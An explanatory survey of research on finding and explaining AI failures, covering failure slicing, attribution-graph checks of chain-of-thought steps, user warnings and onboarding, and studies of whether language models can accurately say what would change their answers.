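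Other methods start with both successes and failures. Slice Finder, which Cabrera and colleagues describe, splits tabular data by its columns and ranks the groups by how badly the model does on them. Pandora builds a decision tree that predicts failure, so it might show that errors are common at dusk if a person or program has labelled the photos by light. Both methods need features to split on, such as a lighting label, which a plain folder of photos lacks.

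Language models can suggest features that nobody has recorded. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this for texts, and *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Lisa Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) does it for pictures. In both, one model looks at samples from two sets and proposes descriptions of how they differ, such as "more often shows snow". Another model then checks each proposal against many more items and ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. The check is necessary because the first model sees only a small sample and can easily propose a difference that doesn't hold generally.

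Such a program would probably propose both snow and dusk for the road photos. Snow is visible in 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, and dusk in 63% and 7%. Both descriptions separate the sets well, so the ranking can't show that one explains the other. The analyst can test for this by first matching the photos by time of day. Among the dusk photos, snow appears in 92% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so it no longer distinguishes them.

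The analyst would still have only ten photos of dry roads at dusk. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) presents a tool that can help fill such gaps. A designer marks what a program ought to detect in a picture, compares this with what it does detect, and has an image generator make new test pictures from a written description. From "a lorry on a dry road at dusk", the analyst could have 200 pictures within the hour, although they may differ from real photos in ways that affect the program. Moore and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and found that design teams seldom looked for failures this early. Several relied on releasing a first version and waiting for users to complain.

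### Right and wrong steps inside a language model

Researchers can also compare a system's internal computation when it succeeds and when it fails. Language models often write out their reasoning in steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the computation behind a wrong step differs from the computation behind a right one.

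The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta. In every layer, they replaced one of the main computing blocks with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output using only a few active features at a time. These features are easier to interpret than the original numbers; one, for example, is associated with multiplication. For each reasoning step, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly words and features influenced each other and the output.

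Graphs from different steps contain different features, so the researchers summarised each graph as a set of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled steps to tell right steps from wrong ones using only these numbers. This method looks for what distinguishes thousands of right steps from wrong ones, whereas activation patching shows whether one place in a model can carry the difference between two inputs.

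The model worked on logical expressions made of "true" and "false", on arithmetic, and on school-level word problems. The table shows how well a classifier trained on one kind of task ranked steps from all three kinds. A score of 100 means the classifier rated every wrong step as more suspicious than every right one, and guessing would score 50.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
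|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

On the task it was trained for, the graph method beat every alternative, including those that used the model's output probabilities or raw internal numbers. It transferred poorly to other tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than the best method without graphs, and two of the other combinations of training and test tasks did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each kind of task has its own patterns of error. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and word problems, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but it apparently needs training examples of each.

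These scores aren't accuracies. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so a program that called every step right would be 98.8% accurate without finding any errors. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the right ones. Among 10,000 steps, it would find 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. For logic and word problems, it had to flag about 80% of the right steps to catch the same share of errors. Many wrong steps had graphs much like those of right steps, but some right steps had graphs unlike those of any error. The method may therefore be better at recognising some right steps than at picking out wrong ones.

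The classifier could also have been detecting something that merely accompanies errors, as snow accompanied dusk. One candidate is the length of the expression, since the model's final answer was right 95% of the time with three operators and only 53% with ten. The researchers compared steps from expressions of the same length, and the graph method kept its lead. A step's position is harder to rule out. People disagreed about how to judge steps that came after a mistake, because 7 × 3 = 21 is correct even if the 3 should have been a 4, so the researchers discarded everything after the first error in each chain. This gave them a clearer definition of failure, but it also made every wrong step the last one kept from its chain, so the classifier might have partly learned to recognise late steps.

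The researchers also changed a suspected cause and ran the model again. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added the remaining 7 first. The graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and got the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs are better evidence of a cause than any difference between graphs, but they are individual cases, and the researchers call them a proof of concept. We don't know how often the same repair would work, or how many right answers it would turn into wrong ones in problems where the model should multiply.

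### Telling people where an AI fails

Developers who know that a program fails at dusk can collect more dusk photos. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether such knowledge also helps the people who use a program. Each of the 225 online workers in the study spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly. In the review task, for example, a warning stated that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of that type.

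The simulated AI was right on 22 of the 30 items each person saw, including 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten that carried warnings. People who saw warnings did significantly better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and 8 for birds, based on the midpoints of the confidence intervals. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The groups did not differ significantly on satellite images, probably because people got about 90% right on their own.

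The warnings helped as intended in one case. People who saw only the AI's answers confused two kinds of woodpecker more often than people who had no AI, and the warning prevented this. Warnings made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues think people benefited there mainly by trusting the AI more on reviews without a warning. That is plausible, since the absence of a warning is also information, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 25 people.

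Surprisingly, the warnings didn't help on those reviews. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer at every warning and otherwise accepted it would have got 26 of 30 right. People with warnings did worse than the 22 they would have got by always agreeing with the AI. Perhaps they didn't realize that they should reverse its answer, or were reluctant to call a review fake just because the AI thought it was genuine. A warning that says what to do instead might have worked better. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

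Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, gave people more information to act on. Their 45 participants watched three videos of a simulated household robot successfully fetching objects, then 12 in which it failed, and chose a way to fix each problem. One group got no explanation. A second learned which action had failed, for example that the robot "could not move its arm to the desired object". A third also learned the reason, such as that the object was too far away.

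People who learned the reason for the failure chose the right fix significantly more often than people who learned only which action had failed, who in turn did better than people with no explanation. The same action can fail for reasons that need different fixes. For example, the arm may not reach a cup because the cup is too far away or because other objects are too close to it. However, telling people the cup is "too far away" almost tells them the fix, so the experiment doesn't show that they understood the robot well enough to predict its next failure. It also can't show whether seeing successes helped, because everyone saw the successful videos first.

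Explanations of failures can also be wrong. Das and colleagues trained a program to write them, and it produced the right sentence 89.7% of the time. It mostly confused similar causes. For example, it might report that an object was hidden when the object wasn't there. When the robot's motors were broken, the program described the robot as working normally about a fifth of the time. A person who relied on that description would have no reason to look for a fault.

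### Learning a tool's limits through practice

An organisation can train people beforehand instead of warning them about each case. Mueller and colleagues summarise a 2011 article in which Shane Mueller and Gary Klein recommended that people learn about intelligent software by using it. Users would watch the tool succeed and fail and, above all, explore its boundary conditions, the circumstances in which it stops working well. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which successes and failures to show.

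Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose a way to choose examples that teach people when to trust an AI. They assume that people decide this by remembering similar cases. A camera operator whose program fails once at dusk, for example, might then distrust it at dusk, in winter, or for lorries, depending on which cases seem similar to her. Each lesson therefore has a radius, which is how far from the original case the person applies it. The method builds a lesson plan by repeatedly adding the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together.

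To teach the radius, it adds two contrasting cases to each example, one just inside the area where the lesson holds and one just outside, where the opposite action is right. Suppose the bank finds it should overrule the model's refusal of applicants who are new to their jobs but have at least five years in the same trade. A good lesson for a loan officer would start with the man who had fifteen years in his trade, then add one applicant with five years and another with four. Without these two, she might overrule the model for anyone who has ever done similar work, or only for people with very long careers.

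During training, people answer each question, see how they and the AI did, read a description of similar cases, and write down what they have learned. In an experiment with online workers who answered questions about short texts, only about half of the trained workers correctly identified where the AI tended to be wrong, and those who did then performed better. People who can spot a pattern in an AI's errors may be better at the task anyway, which would explain part of the difference. Mozannar and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which just seven hand-picked examples made people better at detecting an AI's failures on questions about pictures. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a later method that puts such lessons into words as rules, so people don't have to work them out from examples.

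Research on how people learn from their own mistakes also supports including successes. In *After-Event Reviews* (2005), Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi studied soldiers doing navigation exercises over several days. After each day, one group discussed only what had gone wrong, while another also discussed what had gone right. The second group improved more. At the start, soldiers in both groups had more detailed ideas about their failures than about their successes, presumably because people seldom ask why something worked. Reviewing successes made their ideas about successes more detailed too. This was a field study without the controls of a laboratory experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The soldiers were also learning about their own performance rather than a machine's.

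In a study of worked examples, Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson (2012) found that children learned more about decimals by comparing wrong examples with correct ones than by comparing only correct ones. But in a study of probability problems, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) found that a mixture of right and wrong solutions helped only students who already knew the subject fairly well. Those who knew little did better with correct solutions alone, unless the errors were marked. If the same is true of people learning about AI systems, an experienced loan officer may learn a lot from a model's mistakes, while a new colleague first needs to see how the model normally behaves and then needs someone to point out exactly where it went wrong.

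### What people conclude from a single answer

Most people get no training before they use a language model, so they ask it a few questions and decide what else to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgements. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, including law and logic puzzles.

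For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a pattern that a small language model could learn to predict from the text of the questions. This model predicts a 46% chance that a person will change their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question seems to matter too. Someone who sees the system answer an easy question about colours correctly will probably not revise their view of how well it can answer chemistry questions, but may well revise it if the system gets the easy question wrong.

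Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about income and savings but got a short arithmetic expression wrong. People who had seen a right answer to the economics question became more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right. That inference would be reasonable with a person, since someone who fails at simple things usually fails at hard ones, but language models have less predictable strengths.

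As a result, a better system can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A student tries both and concludes that the first is good for arithmetic and the second for all mathematics. If she then uses the second equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, while every answer from the first will be right.

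Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by predicting what people would believe. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when mistakes counted so heavily that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it. But in that case, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may fail in other places.

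Participants also saw only one answer before they revised their estimate. Seeing a right and a wrong answer to similar questions might teach users more about the limits of the model's competence. The study doesn't test this, but it suggests that the pairs worth showing are those where people expect the model to succeed and it fails.

### What it costs to show mistakes

Showing people a system's failures can make them stop using it even when it is better than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the model's. Mueller and colleagues also cite work showing that errors can reduce trust even when they don't affect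 how well the person and the system perform overall.

Explaining a program's errors can restore people's trust in it, even when that trust isn't warranted. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look for camouflaged soldiers in photos with the help of an automated detector. People who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, unless they had been told why it might err. Those who had been told trusted it and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. Similarly, an operator who hears that the road program "has trouble at dusk" may feel that she now understands it, and accept its answers in fog.

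The order of examples also matters. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Mahsan Nourani and colleagues varied whether people saw a video-analysis system's strengths or weaknesses first. People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do. A training course that opens with a memorable failure would therefore make people careful, but they would also ignore some useful advice.

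A balanced set of examples can also mislead people about how often a program fails. If the road authority shows an operator ten failures next to ten successes, she may conclude that the program is wrong half the time, although it gets 90% of the photos right. She also needs the error rates, which are 48% at dusk and 4% by day.

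## Can a language model say truly what would have changed its answer?

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer and what would have changed it, which they can't do with our loan model. Asking takes little effort compared with searching for a counterfactual or estimating weights, and the reply is easy to read. But a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may describe what would persuade a sensible bank clerk, whether or not it would change the model's answer.

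### Checking an account against behaviour

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same decisions. The model refuses our applicant and explains, "You want to borrow more than half your income." To check this explanation, the bank can write altered applications for which it implies a decision, run the model on each, and count how often the model's decision matches the implied one. Each run has to be a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier explanation may make decisions that fit it.

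| Altered application | Decision the account implies | Model's decision (old formula's score) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan of 15,000 | approve | approve (0.2) |
| Loan of 19,000 | approve | refuse (−0.12) |
| Income of 70,000 | approve | approve (0.5) |
| Loan of 25,000 and ten years in the job | refuse | approve (1.0) |

The account is right about two of the four applications, so its precision is 50%. It implies nothing about an applicant who offers a guarantor, so the bank would leave such a case out of the count.

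*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations and called it counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Bansal's prediction tests on edited cases are an earlier example of the same idea. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how the model answers similar questions.

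The researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of this kind. Three people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and they had to follow the explanation even where it was wrong. About 59% of the questions had an implied answer. GPT-3.5's actual answers matched the implied ones 77% of the time, and GPT-4's matched 81% to 84% of the time. The questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference.

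People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of 0.01). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations more accurate about the model.

However, the test had no comparison group without explanations. Someone who knows that GPT-4 usually gets simple facts right could predict many of its answers without reading its reasoning, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

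### Asking for the smallest change

A stricter test is to ask the model for the counterfactual itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models and three simple tasks in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

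Each task allowed fewer than 2,000 combinations of values, so the researchers could run every model on all of them and map its whole decision boundary. They only needed to know what the model would answer, not whether its predictions were true of real people or houses.

The researchers then asked each model to revise every case so that the model would have given the other answer. In a separate conversation, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained that they measured size by averaging the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range.

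In the table, the first figure in each pair is how often the model's revision actually changed its answer when the revision could be any size. The second is how often it did when the model had to make the revision as small as possible. The last column shows how far the unrestricted revisions of houses went beyond the smallest revision that would have worked, as a share of the largest possible distance.

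| Model | Income | House price | Heart disease | Overshoot (houses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% | 37% |
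| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% | 38% |
| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% | 42% |

When the models were free to change as much as they liked, their revisions nearly always worked, but mostly because they were so large. Asked to make a house expensive, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. Similarly, our applicant could be told that she would have been approved with an income of 200,000, thirty years in her job and a loan of 1,000. That is true, but she would learn nothing from it about where the boundary is.

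When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to cross the boundary. This is like telling her that a loan of 25,000 would have been approved, when the model would still refuse it with a score of −0.6. This mistake is the more harmful one because she might well act on it. The models found the exact nearest revision in only 15% of cases on average, and no model did so in more than 32% on any task.

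Mayne and colleagues tested some other explanations for the failures. To check whether the boundary shifted with the wording of the question, they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama, and 91% of its failed revisions failed under every version. Some models were bad at measuring distance, which could also explain failures, but in a separate test o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time, and the two DeepSeek models did so nearly every time.

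A more likely reason is that the models weren't predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before revising houses. The model calculated the distances correctly but never predicted its own answer about the revised house, and it often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to propose at least five revisions and predict its own answer to each raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that the usual training methods never reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

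All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these percentages may not apply to current models, although the more capable of the seven were not clearly better than the weaker ones. The 2026 studies described below tested newer models, but on different tasks.

### Do the accounts help anyone predict the model?

Harry Mayne is also a lead author of a more favourable study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It also made the comparison missing in 2023, measuring how well others could predict each model's behaviour with and without its explanation.

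A model first answers a question, for example whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same set of records who differs in at most two features. Five other language models predict what the first model will answer about this second patient, once knowing only its answer about the first patient and once with its explanation as well. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and calculated:

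normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanations, so the gain is the net share of those errors that the explanations removed. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a gain of about 35%. A gain of 0 would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

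| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

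Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, neither a larger model nor more reasoning made much difference. The Qwen models' explanations for users were more useful than their raw reasoning, which was about five times as long.

The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Across the models tested, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading in this sense. The explanation may not always have caused the error, though, because the definition also covers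 cases that the predictors would have got wrong without it.

The gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for predictions of diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas like this one, and for some models the explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the explanations didn't systematically conceal the models' use of those facts, at least on that task.

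To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. It fell even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks.

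The difference is consistent but small. An outside model's explanation was still about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own, so most of the benefit came from content that another capable model could have written. Explanations may help partly by giving the predictors a reason to expect the same answer again. Without them, the predictors too often assumed that a change in the case would change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it.

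All the predictors were language models, and the gain was smaller for the more capable ones. With explanations, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79% to 84%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 65% to 77%. The study can't show whether a loan officer or a doctor would benefit as much.

### How both results can be true

The 2025 study required models to name a case just across their own decision boundary. The 2026 study only required an explanation to help someone guess the model's answer to a similar case, and it sorted numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so the exact position of the boundary mattered less. A model can give an explanation that helps with such guesses without being able to name a case just across its boundary. Suppose our applicant receives the explanation "I refused because the loan is large for your income." From this she can predict that the model would also refuse her a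 loan of 35,000 and would probably approve one of 10,000. She can't predict whether it would approve 17,500 or 18,000, and the model may not be able to predict this either.

The two studies also measured success differently. One counted how often a single statement was true, while the other measured how much explanations improved predictions. Those predictions were 64% to 75% right without the explanations, and 18% to 30% were still wrong with them. An explanation can improve a listener's predictions on average even if any particular claim in it is unreliable.

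Newer models could account for some of the contrast, but probably not all. Qwen 3 0.6B is far smaller than any of the seven models in the 2025 study, yet its explanations helped a little.

### Reporting factor weights

A model that can't locate its boundary might still be able to report how much weight it gives each factor. This is hard to check because nobody knows those weights in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to use known weights.

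The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not infer his preferences from common sense. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without giving them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87).

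The researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they would weigh each attribute, so the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their choices. The table shows how well the reported weights matched those the trained models used.

| Stage at which the model reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
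| After further training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. For the last row, the researchers had the models practise reporting on half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The practice also improved, to some degree, the models' reports about choices for which no weights had been trained in.

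This is good evidence that the reports contain real information, but it doesn't show that the models examine their own workings when writing them. Plunkett and colleagues leave that question open. The training that taught a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them.

Even a high correlation might not help our applicant, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose a model that uses the loan formula reports the right constant but half of each weight. The correlation is 1. Yet with an income of 60,000, two years in the job and a loan of 30,000, the reported weights give her a score of −0.5 and a refusal, while the model would actually approve her with a score of 0. Halving all the weights doesn't change which of two flats scores higher, but it can change the result when a decision depends on a cut-off.

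### Training models to predict themselves on ordinary requests

Most requests to language models are messier than a choice between two flats. Until recently, researchers who trained models to explain themselves mainly used planted hints. They added a line to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer was A, then removed it and checked whether the model's answer changed. This showed whether the hint mattered, but success on such tests may not carry over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general ones.

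Their own method, CHIVE, looks for causes that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes, and counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
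4. An independent judge, also a language model, checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function that produced random numbers, and it misstated their range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't describe what they did. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

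A full investigation costs about one to two dollars when Opus runs it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. To avoid mistaking random variation for an effect, the researchers count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference only if it moves by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between, as well as unstable behaviours, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

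Karvonen and colleagues first used these results to test tools that read a model's internal activations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three such tools as well. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

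The researchers then trained models to answer the same kind of question about themselves. A model saw its own response and answered yes or no to a question such as "If the inputs had been called a and b, would your description have changed?" Training improved these predictions for new behaviours, for prompts from a different source, and for planted hints, which the training had not included. Teaching models to write a full explanation of their behaviour worked less well. Those explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse.

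Training didn't seem to give the models any special advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour about as well as Qwen did after the same training, and the same was true with the roles reversed. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and Kang's team found for a model's own explanations. But the outside models in their study had no information about the model being explained. Each had only explained its own answer, which happened to be the same, whereas Llama had been trained on data from many experiments on Qwen. A model may therefore start with a slight advantage in describing itself that another model can overcome with enough data.

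Karvonen's team treat predicting the effect of an edit as a way to measure how much a model can learn about its own behaviour. They acknowledge that the prediction isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more demanding version of the task, built with CHIVE, in which an observer model predicts how often Qwen3.6-27B will show a behaviour after an edit. The training set for this version has 4,520 questions.

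### Finding the counterfactual from outside

The alternative is to ignore the model's account and search for a change to the prompt that changes the answer, much as Wachter and colleagues' method does for a numerical model. This is harder with text because a prompt has no list of numbers to adjust. The output is also a whole text, which can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

Goethals and colleagues handle the output by adding a classifier that scores each response for one characteristic, such as toxicity or political leaning. Their prompt-counterfactual explanations then identify the words or sentences in the prompt without which the characteristic would fall below a chosen level. The search works as follows:

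1. Run the original prompt several times, score the responses and combine the scores, for example by taking their average. If the result is below the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one word with underscores, run the altered prompt the same number of times, and score it again. Repeat this for every word.
3. Keep each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold. Each of these is an explanation on its own.
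4. Combine the remaining words into pairs, then into larger groups, and test them in the same way, starting with the most promising. Skip any group that contains an explanation already found.

The researchers illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, the stories were negative on average, though some were positive. Removing the word "horrible" made the average positive, so that word is the explanation, even though many of the new stories were still negative. To find out how to avoid very negative stories almost entirely, the user would have needed a different threshold, and the search might then have found no explanation.

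The number of runs grows quickly. With ten runs per version, a ten-word prompt needs 110 runs for the first two steps, and testing all 45 pairs would take another 450. Toxic responses are so rare that the researchers used 100 runs per version, which raises the total for a ten-word prompt to 1,100 before any pairs are tested. They stopped each search after 60 seconds or five explanations. For long prompts they masked whole sentences, which reduces the number of combinations but gives a less exact answer.

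Ten runs may also be too few. In one of their case studies, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and an explanation was any set of words that, when masked, left fewer than five of ten articles leaning to the right. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and a certain word has no influence on the lean. Masking that word will still bring the count below five about 17% of the time by chance. If the headline contains ten such words, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will look like an explanation. With 100 runs per word, the 17% drops to about 2%, but the search takes ten times as long. Retesting only the words that the search returns, using fresh responses, would take less computation.

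This may have affected the results. For headlines, the search found an average of 4.8 explanations per prompt for OLMo-2 1B, out of a maximum of five, and nearly all of them were single words. Perhaps the model is so sensitive that any of several words can change its answer, but some of these explanations could be accidents. OLMo-2 1B and the other model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, are both small by current standards. The method only requires running the model, so it should also work on newer and larger ones, but these results don't show how many explanations it would find for them or how short those explanations would be.

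An outside search can be much simpler when the decision involves numbers. Suppose the bank's language model refuses our applicant a loan of 30,000 but approves her colleague for 10,000 on otherwise identical facts. The bank can keep halving the gap by testing the midpoint, trying 20,000 (refused), 15,000 (approved), 17,500 (approved), 18,750 (refused) and 18,125 (refused). These five runs place the boundary between 17,500 and 18,125. The bank would need 50 runs if it repeated each one ten times to allow for random answers. The search assumes that a smaller loan never hurts her chances, which isn't guaranteed with a language model, and it tests only the loan amount, one of her three facts.

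An outside search also tests only the changes that someone has thought of. Masking the names in Gemma's script one word at a time would have broken the code without showing that the names were misleading. An agent tried renaming them because it had a hypothesis to test. A model's own explanation can be an easy source of such hypotheses. If the explanation is that a loan of 25,000 would have been approved, the bank can run that application before telling the applicant, and may find that the model still rejects it.
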